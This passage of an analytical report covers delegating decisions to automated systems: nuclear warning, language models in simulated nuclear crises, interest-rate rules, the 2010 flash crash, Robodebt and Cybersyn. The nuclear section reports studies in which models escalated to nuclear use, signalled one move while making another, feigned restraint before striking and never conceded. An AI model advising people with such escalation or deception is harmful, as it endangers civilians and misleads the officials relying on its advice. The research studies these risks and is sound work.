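The reply is weaker as an argument for removing people, because a person can be useful without being very reliable. Suppose a machine wrongly orders a launch once in 1,000 years, and a person who can only approve or block its orders stops half of the mistaken ones. The rate of mistaken launches falls to one in 2,000 years. If the person stops none of them, the rate stays the same. The person may also block a justified launch, but for a state whose submarines can retaliate later, that is a less serious mistake than launching an unprovoked nuclear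 attack.

This advantage could disappear if designers counted on the person and made the machine quicker to order a launch, or if the person had no independent evidence.

### What engineers can test well

Engineers can test some parts of the warning chain thoroughly, because they have many real examples and soon find out whether the system was right.

| Task | Good test material | What remains uncertain |
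|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Test missiles and space rockets | Many launches at once, or damaged sensors |
| Predicting where a missile will land | Tests with a known landing point | Interference by an enemy |
| Sending messages between command posts | Millions of messages with known contents | Wartime damage to the network |
| Combining data from several sensors | Recordings of real launches and false alarms | Combinations that have never occurred |
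| Judging whether a launch is an attack | Exercises and simulations | Almost everything about a real attack |

At least in peacetime, detection, tracking and communication meet most of the conditions that led people to trust other narrow systems. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop counted early warning with rule-based software among the lower-risk uses of AI.

The same participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where to add AI to nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing each proposal with other ways to get the same benefit, such as changes in military policy. Barrett and colleagues modelled how the United States and Russia could gain time without new software by keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. If both did so and each believed the other had, the median estimate of the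 yearly chance of a mistaken launch fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. Those estimates are very uncertain, but longer missile flights would give leaders more time regardless of how well the warning software performed.

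## What do language models choose in simulated nuclear crises?

No state has announced a plan to let a language model order a nuclear launch, and the companies that test these models for governments say they oppose the idea. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), for example, states that AI should not make nuclear decisions. Researchers still want to know what the models would choose, because the models may help write the options that leaders see. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that American national security agencies have begun using versions of commercial chatbots. It describes a hypothetical staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The commander might then choose from the model's list.

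Two studies from 2024 began this line of research. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, each playing all eight invented nations in a 14-day simulation. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models were sometimes more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its choices.

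### Twenty-one games between three models

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, made the crisis longer and added nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers. One state had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

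On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and separately chose what it would actually do (the action). Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each nuclear action, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being accidentally replaced by an action one to three steps more severe. Only the model that had made the move was told that the result was unintended.

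At least one side launched tactical nuclear strikes, which are limited attacks on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side made a strategic nuclear threat, such as targeting major cities. The first figure may be too high because Payne appears to count every action at least as severe as limited nuclear use, including two that are threats, not strikes.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
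|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages for all-out war amount to three cases, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. (Some of the paper's footnotes say, wrongly, that GPT-5.2 chose it.)

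Deadlines reversed the models' ranking. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost every game against another model. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games, including those against itself, but in all eight games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it appeared restrained for 18 turns, then launched its tactical nuclear campaign on turn 19, just after Gemini had predicted a conventional attack.

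No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Nuclear pressure seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves.

### Did the game reward escalation?

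The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and the larger the gap between the two actions, the more it gained. A side that gained enough territory won immediately. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths. Strategic threats counted at full strength only after either side had used nuclear weapons. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no compromise could leave both better off.

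The instructions added to the pressure. In one scenario, backing down would make allies defect. In another, whichever side held more territory after 15 turns would win all of a disputed mineral deposit. In a third, the models read that the side striking first would "likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, so some of the models' recklessness may have come from playing him as described.

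The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended games, and one of the deadline scenarios included a recommendation to strike first. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. GPT-5.2 may have become aggressive because time was running out, because it was told that restraint would be fatal, or for both reasons.

Payne answers the charge of priming by arguing that the models behaved very differently under identical instructions. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one side was slowly losing territory. This shows that the rules did not force any model to escalate, but they could still have made every model more aggressive.

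A small experiment supports that suspicion. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

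*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Language models learn from published writing, and published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Both explanations could be right, since a model might have learned plenty of escalatory reasoning but use it only when told to win. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say their results cannot settle the question.

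### A hundred and fifty-one scenarios

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used single questions instead of games. Two experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, half about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models advised a named state on what to do. The researchers varied the state and the wording, and asked each question five times with the answer options in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

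In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend against escalation, or recommend threatening or using either conventional force or nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options together made up from 8 per cent of responses for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses recommended a threat. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

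This is much lower than Payne's 95 per cent, partly because Payne's figure counts whole games in which nuclear weapons were used at least once. Those games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides about 31 chances between them to use nuclear weapons. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of such games would include it. Repetition therefore explains a good part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the pressure in Payne's scenarios and from each side reacting to the other.

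On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences aren't necessarily bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and when Jensen and colleagues read a sample of responses, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But if an analyst used a model to predict an enemy's behaviour, the forecast might just be a stereotype of that country.

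Framing had a smaller effect. When Jensen and colleagues told the models that the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Mentioning a tactical strike instead had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

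A model that showed restraint in a crisis did not always cooperate elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

### The same question, a different answer

The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13 per cent.

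Such inconsistency is a problem even if a model is restrained on average, because a leader receives individual recommendations rather than the average. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of ten. If five offices each ask it once, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will receive that recommendation. The offices might then argue over a difference caused by chance rather than evidence. An officer who already favoured a threat could also keep asking until the model recommended one, then present it as independent support.

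Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Elbaum and Panter reran a simplified version of the 2024 game with eight nations, using one small model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

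These results show that users can influence a model with little effort, but they don't show that its advice improves. The score measured only how far each nation escalated, not whether it achieved its goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A low temperature can also make a model repeat the same bad answer more reliably. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

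Small changes in the instructions can have large effects even at a low temperature. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state facing an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians. When the state was certain to win even without launching, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 per cent of runs. That rose to 93 per cent when the prompt also told it to write out its analysis in English, but was 37 per cent when the prompt, still in English, told it to write the analysis in Japanese. An official would have no reason to expect such an instruction to affect whether the model recommended a nuclear attack.

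### Would people have done better?

People have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but they have used them in war games, perhaps because they know nobody will die. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, an American war game played by people in 1983, which ended in a nuclear exchange. In the student thesis on a simulated North Korean crisis, a few participants launched a first strike without any AI advice. Payne's games look alarming by historical standards, so a fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game. Nobody has published that comparison for Payne's simulation or for the benchmark.

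*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes research in which Leo Keay gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and detailed scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Over hundreds of runs, nuclear weapons tended to be used when one side was about to lose the regional war, and their use usually stayed limited. Keay reports similar results from exercises with human players. That makes the model's choices more plausible, but the article gives no figures for either group. The model had also been given insights from earlier war games, so its agreement with the human players is not fully independent.

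Panda and Reddie object to any use of such simulations to learn about human crises. They argue that war games exist to reveal how people judge and argue under pressure, and that a game between models provides data only about models. This is a strong objection to treating Payne's results as a forecast of what presidents would do, but it matters much less when the results are used to study what advice a model might give a president's staff.

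### Newer models and purpose-built systems

Developers have already replaced the models that Payne tested, as he expected, and the benchmark's results apply only to the versions it used. Tests of newer models are scarce and informal. The writer Samuel Fitoussi ran one on his blog in November, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026). He asked each model whether to destroy a missile battery to save 1,000 of its own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but did so 27 times when they were Chinese or Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern. The question didn't specify a nuclear strike, and a few dozen runs on a blog are weak evidence. Still, they suggest that the country involved can affect newer models' choices too, and that even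 closely related models can differ.

The task can affect the results as much as the choice of model. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes models that analysed the war with Iran as it unfolded instead of playing one of the sides. They tended to judge a nuclear detonation highly unlikely but nuclear threats plausible. An intelligence analyst would be more likely to ask a model for this kind of assessment than to ask it to play a head of state.

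A system built for a defence ministry would differ from public models because it would have its own instructions, secret documents and perhaps extra training, and its designers could forbid it to recommend nuclear options. Results from Keay and from Elbaum and Panter suggest that such changes can make a model more restrained, while Touchent's suggest that an innocent-looking instruction can make it less so. Results from public models therefore cannot be used to predict how a purpose-built system would behave, but they are a reason to test that system before anyone relies on it.

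Matlin (2026) goes further in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, arguing that war games run with language models should not inform military plans or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit. Matlin would still use such games to expose the models' failures.

### A decisive test

To find out what causes escalation, researchers would have to change one feature of a game at a time. They could run the same crisis with and without an order to win, with a fixed menu of moves and with free choice, and with and without a deadline, which makes eight versions. Each version would need dozens of games, which is practical with models but not with experienced officials. Some versions should also let both sides gain from a compromise, because a game in which concessions only lose points is a weak test of whether a model will concede.

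Judging a particular system would require comparing it with serving officers and former officials. They would answer the same questions as the system and repeat some of them several weeks later. If the experts also contradicted themselves on half the questions, the models' inconsistency would count less against them. Both the experts and the system would need options that the benchmark left out, such as asking for more information, consulting allies or sending the enemy a private message.

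Researchers could then adapt the experiment proposed earlier for warning teams to test how the system's advice changes officials' final decisions. Automation bias could make a rare bad recommendation matter more than its frequency suggests. Researchers would also have to decide in advance how often the system could recommend an unjustified nuclear threat before they rejected the system. Jensen and colleagues note that even experts can disagree starkly about the right answer.

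## What have automated economic decisions done?

No central bank has let a formula or a program set its interest rate, so the evidence comes from related cases. Economists have compared the rates that Taylor's formula would have produced with the rates the Federal Reserve chose. An American investment firm let an algorithm sell billions of dollars' worth of futures regardless of price, and the Australian government let software decide who owed it money. In the early 1970s, Chile's socialist government started building a computer system to help manage the country's factories.

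### An interest rate of minus 5 per cent

In December 2008, during the financial crisis, the Fed cut its interest rate almost to zero. In May 2009, Glenn Rudebusch's *The Fed’s Monetary Policy Response to the Current Crisis*, published by the San Francisco Fed, estimated how far the Fed would have cut if it could have kept to its past behaviour. He used a version of the Taylor rule that fitted the Fed's decisions over the previous two decades. According to a passage quoted by the Atlanta Fed (2009), the rule lowers the rate by 1.3 percentage points when core inflation falls by one point, and by almost two when unemployment rises by one. Based on the forecasts of the Fed's policymakers, the rule gave a rate of −5 per cent by the end of 2009.

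No central bank can set an interest rate far below zero, because people would hold cash instead of lending at a loss. *Heeding Daedalus* (Williams, 2009) estimated that cutting rates by another four percentage points would have limited the rise in unemployment, and that the zero limit would cost the United States $1.8 trillion in lost output over four years. Human officials faced the same limit, but the Fed also bought huge quantities of bonds and promised to keep rates low for a long time. Taylor's formula includes neither measure, so a central bank bound to it by law would have needed new powers during the crisis.

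Economists had proposed a partial fix in 2000, the "adjusted" Taylor rule. When the formula gives a rate below zero, the adjusted rule holds the rate at the floor and makes up for the missing cuts by keeping it low for longer during the recovery. The Federal Reserve's *Part 2* (2022), a chapter of its June report to Congress, includes this rule among those it compares.

The size of the missing cuts depends on the version of the rule. The table compares four versions using round numbers. The 2009 inputs are inflation of 1 per cent and output 6 per cent below its sustainable level, roughly the conditions in the middle of that year. The 2021 inputs are inflation of 4 per cent and output 2 per cent below that level, the same figures Taylor used in his own calculation.

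| Version of the rule | Rate for 2009 | Rate for 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's original | −0.5% | 6% |
| Twice the weight on output | −3.5% | 5% |
| Neutral rate after inflation of 1 instead of 2 | −1.5% | 5% |
| Both changes | −4.5% | 4% |

The Fed's actual rate was close to zero in both years. All four versions put the 2009 rate below that and the 2021 rate well above it, so they differ on the size of the Fed's error but not on its direction. The size mattered a great deal in 2009, because a rate of −0.5 per cent would have suggested that the Fed had done almost enough, while −4.5 per cent would have been a strong argument for emergency measures.

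Revisions to the data also change the interest rate that the Taylor rule gives. In January 2009, the government estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2008. By 2011 it had revised this to 8.9 per cent. The revision lowered estimated output for that quarter by about 1.3 per cent, enough to lower the interest rate by about 0.6 percentage points in Taylor's original version and 1.3 points in the version with twice the weight on output. Economists later lowered their estimates of how much the economy could sustainably produce, which pushes the rate back up.

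Forecasts add more uncertainty. In July 2009, the St. Louis Fed (2009) put the predictions of individual private forecasters into a single Taylor rule. The forecasters disagreed so much about growth and inflation that the rule gave no clear date for the first rate rise, which came in December 2015.

### Too late in 2021

The rules did better after the pandemic. Using the version in the Fed's July 2021 report, Taylor calculated a rate of 5 per cent. The Fed kept its rate near zero until 16 March 2022, then raised it by only a quarter of a point. By then inflation was 6.1 per cent, the highest since 1982, and unemployment had fallen to 3.8 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve and Inflation* (2022). MNI's *Fed* noted that the Fed later reported that simple rules would have set a rate of between 4 and 7 per cent in the first quarter of 2022. The Fed's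 rate did not go above 5 per cent until 2023.

In *Taylor Rules and the Inflation Surge*, Tatar and Wieland (2024) also find that the rules prescribed higher rates in 2021, but they think the pandemic distorted the rules' results in 2020. Output fell that year partly because lockdowns closed businesses, and cheaper borrowing could not reopen them. Taylor's formula treats a shortfall in output the same way whatever its cause.

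The comparison is also somewhat unfair to both sides. A Fed that followed a rule would have raised rates in 2021, inflation would probably have been lower in 2022, and the rule might never have called for 7 per cent. Nobody knows how many jobs the earlier rate rises would have eliminated.

Lacker and Plosser, two critics of the Fed who are former presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks, want it to refer routinely to rules when it discusses future rates, but without tying policy mechanically to any formula. The record supports this moderate position. In 2021 a rule would have given a useful warning, but in 2009 and 2020 officials needed information that the formula left out. Such warnings are useful only if officials cannot quietly omit them, however. The Fed dropped its comparison with rules from its July 2020 report and restored it in February 2021, which Taylor welcomed in an article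 for the Richmond Fed.

### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that staff of the SEC, which regulates shares, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, published their findings that September. The trades were private and no government had delegated a decision to the software, but the crash shows how quickly automated economic decisions can go wrong at once.

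According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. New York time to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent as many contracts as were traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. Fast trading programs increased the volume by buying many of the contracts and soon reselling them, often to one another. If, for example, 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 900 in the next. If the fast programs then doubled the volume by trading contracts back and forth, the algorithm would try to sell 1,800, even if no new investors wanted to buy.

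The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45 p.m., buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The price then fell by 12.75 index points in about half a second, according to testimony by CME Group, which owns the exchange. This triggered an automatic safeguard that stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, buyers had returned and the price began to rise.

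Machines therefore caused much of the problem and also fixed it. No human supervisor could have assessed the situation and stopped the market in half a second. Like an automatic reactor shutdown, the pause worked because stopping for a few seconds does very little harm if the alarm is false.

But the pause covered only the futures contract. Some individual shares kept falling, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Regulators also introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

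The fast programs had not malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in the contract over four days and found that the fastest traders responded to prices during the crash much as they had before. Fast and slow intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Researchers still dispute how much the selling algorithm was to blame. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and placing fake orders.

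### Debts that people did not owe

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much slower and did much more harm. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they declared. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the royal commission that investigated the scheme.

The department had long compared recipients' declarations with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, officers treated a discrepancy only as a reason to look more closely. Each year they reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and asked employers for exact pay records if necessary. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly without staff.

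The software prompted recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, could not prove their earnings or confirmed the employer's total, it divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period, which was often a year. This was wrong for anyone with irregular earnings, because Australian law bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight.

A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She reports everything correctly. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, the software calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she received it. She gets a bill for $5,850 although she owes nothing.

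Many people were in this position. An expert who wrote a report for the royal commission explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging is particularly unreliable for casual workers and for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Australian governments had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take casual work.

The design also made errors hard to correct. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, yet the department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of the people the online system had dealt with.

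### Warnings that officials ignored

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In early 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and said no legislation was required. By January 2017 newspapers were carrying many reports of wrong debts and the distress they caused, including a young man's suicide. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but ministers defended it.

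Several tribunal decisions rejected debts based on averaged income. The department corrected those cases but continued to use the method on everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had it finalised. They did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, after the government's chief legal adviser had agreed with the critics. Shortly afterwards, a court settlement confirmed that such debts were invalid.

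The commission found "dishonesty and collusion" in the effort to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In March 2026 anti-corruption investigators found that two of the six people the commission had referred to them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the ombudsman investigating the scheme.

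The government had expected its package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Instead, it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a court approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants (The New Daily, *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026). Services Australia expects the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government abandoned the method (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

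Robodebt is strong evidence for keeping officers who can check individual cases, but weaker evidence that senior officials are a safeguard, because officials chose the faulty rule, removed the checks and ignored the warnings. The department later brought in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, but this did not stop the unlawful debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to challenge them, that departments open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider giving an outside body the power to audit them.

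### Chile's control room

Project Cybersyn was meant to keep local managers in charge. Salvador Allende's government had taken over many of Chile's industries, and in 1971 it invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to design a system for running them. Medina's article on the project's history, *Designing freedom, regulating a nation*, describes Cybersyn as an attempt to manage the economy's transition in keeping with Allende's socialist principles.

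Factories were to send production figures by telex, a network of linked teleprinters, to a mainframe computer in Santiago. Software would look for unusual changes, such as a sudden drop in a mill's output, and alert the factory. If the factory did not solve the problem within an agreed time, the alert would go to the managers of its branch of industry, then to those of the wider sector, and finally to the top of the national system. At each of these four levels, which Berrisford describes, managers would decide what to do and could test ideas on a computer model of the economy.

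Beer's team built the telex network and custom software for the mainframe (Cabinet, 2012). In 1972 it also built a prototype operations room with screens and futuristic chairs, but according to Metaphorum the room never became operational. The telex network was the simplest part and probably the most useful. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to find out where goods were short and direct the trucks that were still running.

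A military coup overthrew Allende in September 1973 and ended the project before anyone could test the whole design. Cybersyn therefore cannot show that computers improve economic management, though the strike does show that fast communication can help people make decisions. Beer thought that the team had met its technical goals but that the government had largely kept its old organisation and added some new tools.

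The Chilean system's design is still a useful contrast with Australia's Robodebt, which produced a debt when a recipient didn't respond. In Chile, an unsolved problem was supposed to go to someone with more authority.

### Who could stop the machine?

| | Interest-rate rule | 2010 crash | Robodebt | Cybersyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks between decisions | Fractions of a second | Thousands of letters a week | Hours or days |
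| What people could reverse | The rate, but not lost jobs | Most price falls and some trades | Debts, but not the distress | Most production decisions |
| Who could halt it | The committee, or legislators if a law imposed the rule | The seller or the exchange | Ministers and senior officials | Managers at every level |
| What ended it | Nobody has tried one | An automatic pause stopped the fall in futures | Legal advice and court cases | A military coup |

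Economic decisions are generally safer to delegate than a missile launch, because people can correct many economic errors but cannot recall a missile. Suppose an algorithm sets the interest rate half a point too high and the committee reverses this after six weeks. Someone with a $300,000 variable-rate loan pays about $170 too much, a tolerable loss in exchange for learning that the algorithm needs work.

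But a reversible error can still do lasting damage if people leave it in place. If the same half-point error lasted three years, the borrower would pay $4,500 too much, and firms might close in the meantime. A committee might not notice the error for a long time, because feedback on interest rates is slow and unclear. In Robodebt, the evidence of error was public within months, but the people who could stop the scheme had promised savings and did not want to admit a mistake.

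Decisions made quickly can also be impossible to correct. A bank run could force a government to act within hours, and a failed bank may not reopen. The stock market had a safe default because trading could be paused. Interest rates have no safe default, since leaving them unchanged is also a decision. The Fed's mistake in 2021 was keeping its rate near zero all year.

Reversibility therefore depends on the institution as much as on the type of decision. Before delegating, a government should work out how soon someone would notice an error, whether that person could and would stop the system, and how much harm would remain afterwards. Interest rate decisions are easy to reverse by these measures in ordinary times. Debt collection in Australia should have been too, since a letter is easy to withdraw, but the government gave officials too little reason to withdraw the letters.

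### A trial for an algorithmic central bank

The obvious way to test Mallaby's algorithmic Fed is to replay history, giving it only the figures that officials had at the time. This works for a simple formula but is much less informative for a language model, because its training data probably includes accounts of how the 2008 crisis and the inflation of 2021 ended.

A better trial would test the algorithm on future decisions. The central bank would freeze the algorithm and, before each meeting, publish the algorithm's chosen rate and its forecasts of inflation and unemployment for several possible rates. The committee would still set the actual rate. After ten years, economists could compare about 80 sets of forecasts with those of the bank's staff and check how often the algorithm chose an absurd rate. They could not tell directly whether its rates were better than the committee's, because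 the economy would have responded only to the committee's.

The trial should include missing and misleading data. In late 2025, for instance, a government shutdown prevented American statisticians from collecting most of October's consumer prices. An algorithm that filled the gap with a wrong number without flagging it would have failed an important test.

Crises would still be rare. At the rate Danielsson and Uthemann calculated, one country would have about a 21 per cent chance of a systemic financial crisis in ten years. Fifteen countries running similar trials over that period could expect three or four crises in total, though these would probably happen at about the same time and have the same cause.

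Testing whether people believe an algorithm's promises would require giving it real power. A central bank could give it a little power if it had done well in the first stage. Whenever its choice differed from the committee's by a quarter of a point, a lottery would decide which to adopt. The committee could overrule the algorithm, but would have to publish its reasons immediately. Disagreement at a third of meetings would produce about 27 lotteries in ten years, too few to measure an effect on jobs or inflation. But researchers could measure within minutes how much each decision surprised financial markets, and could track whether investors expected lower inflation in the long run.

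The committee's vetoes would also be informative. If it mostly blocked unpopular rate rises before elections, and inflation then rose, Friedman's supporters would have good evidence for limiting officials' discretion. If it mostly overruled the algorithm because of events missing from the data, and the committee's reasons still seemed sound a year later, that would be evidence for leaving the decision with people.
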